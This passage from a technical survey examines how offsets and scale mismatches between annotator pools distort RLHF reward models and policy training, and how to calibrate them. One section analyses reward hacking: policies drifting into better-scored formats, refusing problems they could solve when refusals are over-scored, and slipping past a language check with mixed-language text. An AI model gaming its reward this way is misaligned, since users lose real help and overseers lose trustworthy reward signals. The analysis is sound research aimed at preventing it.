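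The way a vendor merges votes therefore affects a DPO policy too. When each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time, training on individual labels raises the policy's probability of producing that response rather than the worse one from 50% to 84%. Training on the majority vote of three annotators raises it to 93%. If each pair has only one label, the size of the increase also depends on when training stops.

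The table compares the methods. It assumes that the policy can't change the domain of a prompt, and ignores clipping.

| Method | Does an offset bias the average update? | Does an offset add noise? | Does a difference in scale survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | No | Yes, often a lot | Yes |
| One baseline for all prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| PPO with a value function | Only if $\lambda$ is below 1, until the value function learns the offset | Until the value function learns the offset | Yes |
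| RLOO and Dr. GRPO | No | No | Yes |
| GRPO | No | No | No, but real differences between prompts vanish too |
| Batch mean and batch standard deviation | No, but it shrinks every update | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt mean and domain standard deviation | No | No | No, and differences within the domain survive |
| DPO | No | No | Yes |

### Experiments with several tasks

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on rewards from separate annotator pools while varying the normalisation. The closest experiments mix tasks whose automatic rewards behave differently.

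*GoLongRL* trains models to use long documents. Its 22,965 examples cover nine tasks, each with its own automatic metric, such as an exact match with the right answer, ranking quality, or the overlap between a summary and a reference. It uses no human preference labels. To see how much the average size of the advantages varied between tasks, Lv and colleagues divided its standard deviation across tasks by its mean. The result was 0.54 under Dr. GRPO, 0.34 under GRPO and 0.18 with their domain-level formula.

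After training with the full new method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0 on six benchmarks, only slightly above the 62.2 it reached with GRPO. Compared with GRPO, it gained 4.5 points on questions about large collections of documents and lost 2 points on a retrieval test. The method normalises advantages to make them more equal, and it also gives more weight to successes on difficult prompts. Changing one setting of the difficulty weighting moved the average between 61.3 and 63.0, so a poor choice did worse than plain GRPO. Lv and colleagues didn't test the normalisation by itself, so we can't tell from these figures whether it helped.

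Part of their explanation for why tasks differ is also doubtful. They expect graded metrics to vary more than right-or-wrong ones, but for a given average, right-or-wrong rewards have the largest possible variance of any rewards between 0 and 1. If the graded tasks did produce larger advantages, the likely reason is that their average scores differed.

*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to decide which of several larger models should help with each question. The training questions came from two datasets, and the rewards were again automatic. *ReCal* normalises each component of the reward separately, gives more weight to prompts whose responses earned very different rewards, and then normalises the advantages within each dataset. The weighting partly restores the information that GRPO's division removes.

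Across seven question-answering datasets, *ReCal* gave exactly the right answer 48.1% of the time, compared with 41.4% for an earlier method, Router-R1. Without the weighting and the per-dataset normalisation it scored 45.6%, so those two steps together added 2.5 points. During part of Router-R1's training, results improved on one dataset while getting worse on the other. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in reward between the datasets, which is plausible, but they didn't test per-dataset normalisation on its own.

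Such gains may be modest partly because equal advantages don't produce equal updates. An update is the advantage multiplied by a gradient, and the size of the gradient depends on the task. *PAC* (2026), a method for choosing which tasks to train on, estimates the size of a task's updates from the average size of its advantages, assuming that gradients change little from task to task. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes normalising advantages within each task as equalising the scale of the gradients.

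Measurements in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) contradict that assumption. Wu and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, sampling every task equally often. The squared gradient size was up to 15 times larger for code than for mathematics problems. In a separate mixture of three mathematical tasks, it was up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for the others. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but this relationship did not hold between tasks.

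The 33-fold difference is equivalent to giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times higher, even though GRPO had already put the rewards on one scale. The larger gradients didn't bring larger improvements. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the mixed tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematical ones. An annotator pool that doubles one domain's reward scale would therefore add to an imbalance that may already be larger than that.

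### Several scores for one response

GRPO does not remove a scale mismatch when a laboratory adds several scores before normalising, as it might if one pool labelled helpfulness and another labelled safety. Suppose reply A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and reply B scores 1 and 1.5. A has the higher total, 3 to 2.5. If the safety pool's scale were three times as large, B would have the higher total, 5.5 to 5, and dividing both totals by the same standard deviation would not change the order.

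*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately across the replies to a prompt, adds the results, and normalises the total over the batch. In the example, A's lead on helpfulness then equals B's lead on safety, so the two replies tie whatever the scale of the safety scores. The method again discards the original sizes of the leads, even though A's lead on helpfulness was twice B's lead on safety.

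*GDPO* argues that adding rewards before normalising them hides information. If one response meets neither of two requirements and another meets one, their totals are 0 and 1. If the second response meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO normalises the totals, so it gives the same pair of advantages in both cases. *GDPO* normalises each reward before adding, so the advantages in the second case are twice those in the first.

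*GDPO* tests its method on models that learn to call software tools, with one automatic reward for a correct call and another for the required format. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards left accuracy at 29.3% but reduced correct formatting to zero. This may be partly because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When a group's responses differ only in format, GRPO's division scales that small difference up to match a difference in correctness, and without the division the signal stays weak.

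In *GDPO*'s experiments on mathematics problems, the second reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on the AIME competition after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before either, though with far longer answers. On code, GDPO raised the share of tests passed in one benchmark by 2.6 percentage points over GRPO when there were two rewards, but had no clear advantage in passing tests when there were three.

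The same experiments are a rare direct test of scale, because a weight on a reward is a scale factor. Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward for a 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the correctness weight at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. Overlong answers clearly increased only at 0.25. The length limit was much easier to meet than the problems were to solve, so the policy met it at almost any weight. A twofold mismatch in scale between annotator pools might similarly do little harm where one quality is easy to achieve, and more where two qualities compete and are about equally difficult.

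*CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a related problem in methods that use the correlations between rewards to set the size of the update. A reward with a large scale can dominate that calculation and suppress the signal from rewards with smaller scales. The paper's remedy balances the rewards' influence on the divisor but still adds the rewards at their original scales, so in the example of the two replies, the safety pool's larger scale would still determine which reply wins.

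## How a mismatch can invite reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it earns higher scores without giving better responses. Every learned reward has errors that make this possible, and a mismatch between domains can make them easier to exploit. If one domain's scores have a larger scale, training pushes the policy further in that domain, where it may reach errors it would otherwise have missed. If one domain's scores have a positive offset, the policy can score higher by making its responses look as though they belong to that domain. And if a laboratory picks prompts or training examples by raw score, domains with inflated scores will be overrepresented. The evidence for these arguments is uneven.

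### Pushing one domain too far

The argument about scale holds only if real quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the starting model, and if a larger scale moves the policy further.

The evidence for the first premise goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

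$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the reward model's size and data. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

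The second premise follows from the formula for the best policy. Suppose the scores of the starting model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is then $s^2/2\beta^2$ nats from the starting model, so $d$ is proportional to $s$, and doubling a domain's scores doubles $d$. The effect is similar without a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so if updates in one domain are twice as large, $d$ there should be about twice as large at any given step.

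Rescaling all the scores should make no difference, because the Adam optimiser adjusts for the overall size of the updates. Adam can't correct for rescaling only one domain, because it applies the same adjustment to a batch that contains both domains.

Suppose coding and advice have the same curve, and the laboratory tunes training so that coding stops at its peak. If the advice scores are half as large as they should be, the policy stops at half the best distance from the starting model and still gets 85% of the possible gain in advice. If they are twice as large, it goes twice the best distance and gets only 61%. Beyond about 2.7 times the best distance, the policy is worse than the starting model, so an inflated scale is more dangerous than a compressed one.

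This calculation combines two results. Gao and colleagues used one source of labels throughout, so they didn't test whether a domain with a larger scale goes wrong sooner. They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared where responses fell in its reward model's internal representation and used GPT-4 to identify the ones that hacked the reward. Those responses were much further from the starting model's responses than ordinary ones were, which fits the idea that the reward model's worst errors appear once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

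Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of labels allows a policy to go. In their simplified model, the real gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence in nats, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing $K$ further can't raise this limit and could do harm if the reward model is imperfect.

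Under the formula, doubling a domain's scale quadruples $K$, say from 2 nats to 8. The laboratory would need at least $e^6$, or about 400, times as many comparisons for the labels to support the extra 6 nats. If a pool supplies few but emphatic labels, training could therefore push its domain furthest even though the data support that domain least.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model they trained, the best achievable gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, at 0.803. They selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, and trained no policy. All the labels came from one artificial judge, so the results are not direct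 evidence about separate pools.

A larger reward scale isn't always a warning sign. Careful annotators produce larger gaps than hurried ones, but their labels also contain more information, so the policy may be able to move further safely in their domain. A larger scale is a problem when accuracy doesn't increase with it. The margin loss described earlier can cause this when annotators habitually choose "much better".

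### Moving into a better-scored domain

An offset cancels when every response to a prompt receives it, but not if the reward model makes the offset depend on the response and the policy can choose what kind of response to write.

In the earlier example, every advice score is 3 points too high, and the clean repair of the crashing function scores 2. Another response that gives friendly, general tips on avoiding such bugs but no repair has a quality of 0. If the reward model treats that response as advice, it scores 3 and outscores the repair.

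The labels don't determine whether this will happen. Advice responses always came with advice prompts in the training data, so the reward model could have learned to add the 3 points for either one. If it adds them for the prompt, the tips score 0 and the repair scores higher. A real model might add some of the points for each.

The policy also has to sample the response during training, and the extra reward has to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes the tips 1% of the time and the clean repair otherwise. With $\beta$ at 0.5, scoring the tips 1 point above the repair raises their share to only 7% under the best policy. A 3-point lead raises it to 80%, and the two responses are equally likely at a lead of 2.3 points. An offset that has little effect in one training run can therefore make the tips the usual response in the next, after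 a modest change to the scores or the penalty.

A policy can also change domain by refusing. Suppose a working repair scores 2, a broken one scores −1, and an honest refusal deserves 0. Attempting the repair then scores higher on average than refusing if the policy succeeds more than a third of the time. If refusals score 1 point too high, perhaps because the reward model learned about them from a separate pool of safety annotators, the policy has to succeed more than two thirds of the time. It would therefore learn to refuse problems that it could solve half the time.

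In a long conversation, a policy can exploit even an offset that depends only on the prompt. An assistant that adds life advice to the end of a coding answer may lead the user to ask for advice next. If training sums rewards over the whole conversation, the policy benefits from the change of subject.

The closest evidence for an offset attached to responses comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had noticed in commercial work that RLHF made language models favour a particular format whatever the user asked for. They attribute this to the reward model reading the prompt and response as one sequence, which makes it hard to learn an offset for the prompt alone. If all the responses to requests for academic papers look like academic papers, the model can attach the offset to the combination of request and format.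 An academic paper written in response to a request for a short brief may then receive part of that offset.

To study this, they built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs covering 20 formats and trained a reward model from Llama-2-7B. The reward model gave technology articles far higher scores than other formats. In one test, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and GPT-4 wrote responses in several formats. A technology article about a "Smart Health Plate" scored −3.01, higher than the requested advertisement, which scored −3.15.

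Their remedy adds a small layer that predicts a prompt's average score from the prompt alone. The reward model's training penalises the distance between the actual scores and this prediction, and the developers subtract the prediction from the reward when they train the policy. With the remedy, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The penalty must have reversed their order by changing what the reward model learned, because the subtraction takes the same amount from every response to the prompt.

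The results for trained policies are mixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO against each reward model. With the remedy alone, the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, rose from 29.5 to 31.6, but the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. Adding a correction for length raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67. The remedy also lowered the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs from 89.7% to 74.0%. None of these tests measured how often the trained policy used the wrong format. The study shows that a reward model can prefer the wrong format, but the claim that policies learn to exploit this preference is based on the developers' experience.

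Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found a more general reason to worry. They paired responses from the training data of QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, with randomly chosen prompts. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values, so much of each gap evidently came from the responses themselves, whether or not they answered the prompt.

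They split the reward into a part that depends on both prompt and response and a part that depends on the response alone:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y).$$

To find the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ between two responses, they look for the value that leaves no average preference between them once it is subtracted:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac12.$$

Suppose a long answer beats a short one by 3 points on one prompt, 2 on another, and 1 on a prompt that asks for brevity, all equally likely. The prompt-free gap is the average, 2. Subtracting it leaves prompt-related gaps of 1, 0 and −1. On the last prompt, the prompt-related gap correctly favours the short answer, but the total score still favours the long one.

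Mao and colleagues then trained reward models by prioritizing pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps. On a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. Policies also improved in a separate test, where using their reward model to pick the best of 32 responses gave a length-adjusted win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for an ordinary reward model.

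A term that depends only on the response doesn't cancel, unlike the prompt-only offset $c(x)$. An offset that the reward model recognises from the response would belong to $r_2$. The paper's training method wouldn't detect it if both responses in every pair came from the same domain, because the offset would cancel within the pair. A laboratory could look for it more directly by scoring advice responses against coding prompts.

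*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* suggests that policies might learn to earn more reward by changing language, but this remains an inference because the study trained no policy. Its test also translated both the prompt and the response, so the 8-point difference between the English and Ukrainian versions of one reply is not the amount a policy would gain by answering an English question in Ukrainian.

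Guo and colleagues used their corrected scores to train policies on groups of responses in several languages, but the policies couldn't increase their reward by choosing a language. The training system assigned a language to each response and gave zero reward to a response in any other language.

### Choosing prompts and data by raw score

A mismatch can distort training even if the policy does nothing unusual. A laboratory can raise the measured reward just by changing the mix of domains it trains on. If coding responses average 1.5 and advice responses average 4.5, an even mix averages 3. Moving to 80% advice raises the average to 3.9, although no response has improved.

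Filtering by score can automatically favor one domain. Suppose scores in both domains are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in coding and 2 in advice because the advice scale is twice as large. A filter that keeps everything above 2 keeps 2% of the coding responses and 16% of the advice responses. If the domains start with equal numbers of responses, advice makes up 87% of the filtered data. Adding 1 point to every advice score, with no difference in scale, would have the same effect at that threshold. A policy trained on the filtered data gets few coding examples, and its advice examples are less exceptional than their scores suggest.

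Systems that choose prompts during training can also be vulnerable. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a scheduler that groups related prompts and favours those whose responses receive the most varied rewards. This is sensible for right-or-wrong rewards, because the variance $p(1-p)$ is largest when the policy's success rate $p$ is one half.

With reward-model scores, the same rule can be misleading. Doubling a domain's scores quadruples their variance, so its prompts look four times as informative. An offset has no such effect, because adding a constant doesn't change the variance. McKenzie and colleagues recommend rescaling the variances to a common range from 0 to 1, and warn that a scheduler may otherwise favour prompts "due purely to scale differences rather than genuine informativeness". They leave the problem to future work, and their main experiments used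 mathematics questions, whose answers a program can mark right or wrong.

A mismatch could fool a system that uses average scores. Guo and colleagues' system for assigning languages keeps a running average of the reward in each language and, apart from some random exploration, picks languages with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{average}/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.3 during training. For general questions, an undeserved advantage of 0.024, the size of the correction in the earlier Korean and Chinese example, would raise a language's odds by only about 8% even at the lowest temperature. The effect is small because similarity scores are small numbers. With raw reward-model scores, an offset of 3 points at the same temperature would multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and that language would crowd out nearly all the others.

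Prompt selection can also worsen over-optimization in one domain. If a domain's scores were doubled, a variance-based scheduler would select more prompts from it, and methods such as RLOO would make larger updates from each prompt. The policy would then change faster in that domain, and the laboratory might take the rising reward as confirmation that the scheduler was working well.

### How much normalising within a prompt prevents

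A sceptic can reply that modern training methods already correct most of the mismatch, since RLOO and GRPO cancel shared offsets and GRPO also removes differences in scale. The danger would then come mainly from older methods and carelessly designed filters.

The reply is strongest on scale. But GRPO's full-size updates also reach prompts where the score differences are mostly error. Gao and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of a higher score that reflects real quality is

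$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variance across a prompt's responses, half of the apparent improvement is real. If the responses are so similar that the variance in quality is only a tenth of the noise variance, only 9% of the improvement is real. GRPO optimises equally strongly in both cases. A laboratory that adopts it to control one domain's inflated scale may therefore overoptimise another domain where people had little preference between responses.

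Normalisation helps much less when a response changes domain. In a group of eight with seven clean repairs at 2 points and one set of tips at 3, the average is 2.125, so the tips get an advantage of +0.875 and each repair gets −0.125. After GRPO's division, these become +2.65 and −0.38. The tips would get the same +2.65 whether they led by 0.01 points or 100, so the division caps the reward for switching but reinforces a tiny offset as strongly as a huge one. Rarity limits the damage, because a response that the policy writes 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and one that it never writes can't be reinforced.

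A check outside the reward model can close this gap, as the zero reward for answering in the wrong language does, but it has to recognise the domain. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* shows how that can fail when Hindi content is wrapped in English. Each language had its own threshold, set so that half of the ordinary examples would pass. A standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the mixed examples as English, which has the lower threshold, and 75% of them passed. The mixed examples were written for the paper, but a policy under training would have an incentive to find similar ones.

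Filters and schedulers act before the policy's update, so normalising the advantages afterwards can't bring back the prompts they passed over.

| How the mismatch does harm | Subtracting the prompt's average | Also dividing by its standard deviation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger scale pushes one domain too far | Doesn't help | Removes the difference in scale, but amplifies noise where responses are similar | Training experiments show overoptimisation, but with a single source of labels |
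| The policy moves into a better-scored domain | Helps only if the offset belongs to the prompt | Caps the size of the push but not its direction | Reward models prefer some wrong formats; developers report that policies follow, without measuring it |
| Raw scores decide what to train on | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Arithmetic and a published warning |

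## Ways to put separate pools on one scale

A laboratory can adjust the scores of a finished reward model, or it can collect new labels that connect the domains. Adjusting scores costs almost nothing, but each method requires assuming which responses are equally good. New labels can replace some of those assumptions with evidence. No published experiment seems to have aligned scores from separate annotator pools, so the evidence comes from automatic metrics, simulated annotators, rankings of language models and school exams.

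### Centring and standardising by domain

The simplest adjustment, centring, subtracts each domain's average score $\mu_d$. Standardising also divides by the domain's standard deviation $\sigma_d$:

$$r'(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}.$$

Centring removes an offset, and standardising also removes a difference in scale. The laboratory needs only a sample of scored responses from each domain. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, roughly the value in the Cambridge language test, the average of 400 responses has a standard error of 0.25 points.

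Centring assumes that the sampled responses are equally good on average in every domain, and standardising assumes that they also vary equally in quality. Suppose a language model writes excellent, consistent code and uneven advice, and the reward model's scores are already correct:

| Response | Correct score | After centring | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better repair | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
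| Worse repair | 2.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Better reply | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Worse reply | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Centring puts the better reply above both repairs, although both repairs are better than that reply. Standardising makes a trivial difference between two repairs look as large as the difference between a decent reply and a poor one. Both methods also hide the model's weakness at advice, because they set every domain's average to zero.

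The assumption is safer when the same responses appear on both sides, as they do in a test with translated answers.

The batch penalty from Hong and colleagues builds a weak form of centring into reward-model training. For a batch of $B$ labels, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) + r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

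With domain averages of 8 and −8, as in the earlier example, the squared average in random batches of 128 labels is only about 0.5. Penalising each domain's average separately would raise this figure to 64 and pull the two averages together far more strongly. This would need no extra labels, but it would make the same assumption as centring.

Hong and colleagues report that the original penalty, with $\lambda$ at 0.01, raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy in ranking responses to the same prompt from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hardest RM-Bench pairs. Its accuracy on the easiest pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

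### Matching medians

Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, match medians instead of averages. They trained a model on medical videos from eight sources, with tasks such as locating a surgical instrument and describing an operation. The reward for locating an instrument was the overlap between the predicted and correct positions, and its median was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.12 in another. For each combination of dataset and task, they converted the raw reward $x$ to

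$$r = \sigma\!\left(3\,\frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{IQR}}\right),$$

where the IQR, or interquartile range, is the width of the middle half of the values. The median reward becomes 0.5 everywhere, and a few extreme values have little effect on the conversion.

Su and colleagues calculated the medians from the model's answers before reinforcement learning, so a reward above 0.5 means that an answer beats the model's typical starting performance on that dataset. This is a sensible way to give easy and hard datasets equal attention, but equal rewards don't mean equal quality, because an answer with an overlap of 0.12 is poor whatever reward it gets.

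In Su and colleagues' experiment, the instrument-location score rose from 0.177 to 0.202 with the normalisation, and accuracy on a surgical safety check stayed at about 89%. Without it, the score fell to 0.010 and the accuracy to 2%. They attribute these drops to datasets with large raw rewards dominating the training. That explanation is doubtful, because they used GRPO, which already cancels offsets and scale differences when each prompt has a single reward.

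Their format rule is another possible explanation. They multiply the location reward by 0.4 if the answer's format is invalid. An answer with no overlap earns zero under the raw metric, so the rule has no effect on it. The logistic conversion gives such an answer a small positive reward, which the rule can then reduce. Video summaries had no such rule and didn't collapse without normalisation. The experiment would be weak evidence about annotator pools in any case, because it used automatic metrics and a language-model judge.

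### Subtracting a reference response

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also used reference answers, but shifted all scores by one constant so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero. This moves coding and advice scores by the same amount, so any mismatch between them remains. A separate constant for each domain would align their levels if the labellers wrote equally good code and advice.

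Meta's *The Perfect Blend* (2024) uses a reference $y_{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt:

$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

A response that scores 1 point above its reference gets 0.73, however large the offset. A difference in scale remains, since doubling the advice scores would raise that 0.73 to 0.88.

The method needs one reference per prompt and depends on the reward model scoring each reference correctly. If the model scores a reference 1 point too low, every response to that prompt gets too high a result, and a response exactly as good as the reference gets 0.73 instead of 0.5. The references may also be better in one domain than in the other, a weakness shared by the fixed references that recent judges use.

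### Estimating an offset from outside votes

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates an offset from human votes. The paper reports that reward models overrated certain language models' responses relative to those models' results in Chatbot Arena. The Arena gives each language model an Elo rating, and a 100-point lead implies that people will prefer the higher-rated model's answer 64% of the time.

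They generated answers to 20,000 prompts with an overrated model $O$ and a reference model $R$. They then looked for the constant $\Delta$ that brings the reward model's average prediction as close as possible to the win rate implied by the ratings:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^O + \Delta - s_i^R\big) \approx \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}.$$

Finally, they relabelled the pairs with the corrected scores and trained the reward model on them. For one Skywork reward model, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench overall, and from 68.7% to 73.9% on the benchmark's chat questions. The correction did not help the reward model with the smallest initial bias, whose accuracy fell from 66.3% to 66.0%.

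CHARM corrects a reward model's bias towards one model's answers, but it doesn't correct differences in score level between domains. Arena votes can't correct those differences either, because voters compare two answers to the same prompt and never compare code with advice. The votes could help to align the scales of the scores. With separate win rates for coding and advice prompts, a laboratory could find the multiplier for each domain that makes its predictions match the votes. The two multipliers would be comparable only if similar people voted in both domains.

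### Why matching ranks is not enough

Converting scores to ranks does not avoid all these assumptions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, warn that ranks alone don't justify adding scores from different judges. The same problem arises between domains. Suppose three repairs have qualities of 10, 2 and 1, and three replies have qualities of 3, 2 and 1. Both sets get ranks of 3, 2 and 1. If a new version of the language model produces the best repair instead of the middle one, and the middle reply instead of the best one, the total rank stays the same but the total quality rises by 7 points.

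When several judges score the same responses, Afrin and Shihab subtract a constant from each judge's scores and divide the result by a second constant. They say the calibration data must be separate from the data used for training, search and final evaluation. If equal steps in a judge's raw score don't represent equal steps in quality, they recommend learning a conversion from a shared target. One method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls but can otherwise take any shape.

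This approach is sounder than centring by domain because the judges all score the same responses. But it corrects each judge only on average, so a judge can still be too generous on particular prompts. It also can't detect errors that all the judges share. If every judge scores confident advice 1 point too high, the scores are the same as if confident advice really were 1 point better, and only evidence from outside the judges can show which is true.

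### Labels that align the pools' noise

Having both pools label the same pairs connects their scales, because it shows how large a gap each pool's choices imply between the same two responses. It doesn't show how high one domain's scores should be relative to the other's, because each label still compares two responses to one prompt. Finding that out requires people to compare responses to different prompts or rate responses from both domains on one standard.

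| Design | What it can align | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pools label the same pairs | Scale | The pools judge the shared prompts differently from their usual ones |
| The same annotators label pairs in both domains | Scale | They are more careful in one domain than in the other |
| Annotators rank improvements from both domains by size | Scale | The question is unfamiliar and may be hard to answer |
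| Annotators compare responses to different prompts | Levels, and scale if the responses range from poor to good | They favour one kind of task |
| One panel rates responses from both domains | Levels and scale | A rating of 4 means different things for code and advice |

Suppose the coding and advice pools each label 400 pairs of responses with similar differences in quality. The coding pool chooses the better response 88% of the time and the advice pool 73%, which correspond to score gaps of about 2 and 1 in log-odds. Doubling the advice scores puts them on the coding pool's scale. The standard error of that multiplier is about 0.27.

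The conversion predicts how the coding pool would have chosen, so it works whether the advice pool was hurried or cared less about the difference. The laboratory still has to decide whose choices should set the scale, and no multiplier can reconcile pools that often prefer different responses.

The shared prompts have to suit both pools. A question about what an error message means might work. A 200-line program wouldn't, because general annotators would guess, and the laboratory would overestimate how noisy they are when judging advice. Using annotators who are competent in both subjects can avoid this problem, though finding them is difficult. They label a sample of each pool's usual prompts, and the laboratory compares each pool's labels with theirs.

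ResponseRank, the method from Kaufmann and colleagues described earlier, sorts each annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then adds an imaginary comparison of zero strength at the end and trains the reward model to reproduce the order. If $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ are the score gaps in that order, the model's probability for it is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{s_l}}.$$

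The 1 in the denominator represents the imaginary comparison. With only one real comparison, the formula becomes $\sigma(s_1)$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

Only the order of each annotator's own comparisons counts, so calling every preference "much better" gives an annotator no extra influence. The method needs a record of who made each label and a useful signal of preference strength, which isn't always available. On the MultiPref dataset, ranking each annotator's comparisons by response time worked poorly. The 3-point improvement from ranking by agreement came without using separate groups, so the evidence that they help comes mainly from simulations.

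ResponseRank also can't link two pools if each ranking contains only one pool's domain. A shared annotator could link them by judging whether the clean repair improves on the clumsy one by more than the tactful reply improves on the blunt one. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of comparisons can determine scores up to an offset and a multiplier. This design would align the scales without anyone having to judge whether a repair is as good as a reply.

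### What exam boards do

Exam boards face a similar problem when one year's paper is harder than the last and different students sit each paper. If the papers share some questions, known as anchor items, the students' results on those questions show which group is more able, and the board can attribute the rest of the difference in marks to the papers. But if one group happened to study an anchor question in class, that group will look more able than it is. Pairs that two annotator pools both label work in the same way and have the same weakness.

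When papers share no questions, exam boards can ask examiners to compare students' work directly. An examiner reads one script from each paper and decides which is better, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. In a method called simplified pairs, the analyst uses the scripts' existing marks to find the difference at which examiners choose each script half the time. If they are evenly split when the script from the old paper has 5 more marks, the new paper is about 5 marks harder.

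The simplified pairs method needs neither a new Bradley–Terry scale nor repeated comparisons of the same script, according to *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* (2022). Benton notes in *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* that judges can therefore use their limited time to cover as many different examples as possible.

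The simplified pairs method suits a finished reward model, because every response already has a score. *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* reports a mathematics study in which the examiners' estimate closely matched the result of traditional equating. But the examiners were experienced judges comparing work in one subject, so the result is more encouraging for comparing two kinds of coding prompt than for comparing code with advice.

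### How many bridge comparisons are needed

Suppose the scores within each domain are known and the scales already match. If $\delta$ is the offset of the advice scores, the probability that people prefer a repair to a reply is

$$p = \sigma\big(r_{\text{code}} - (r_{\text{advice}} - \delta)\big).$$

In statistical terms, each bridge comparison provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about $\delta$. This is largest when $p$ is one half, where it equals $\tfrac14$. With $m$ independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated offset is therefore at least

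$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m/4}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt m}.$$

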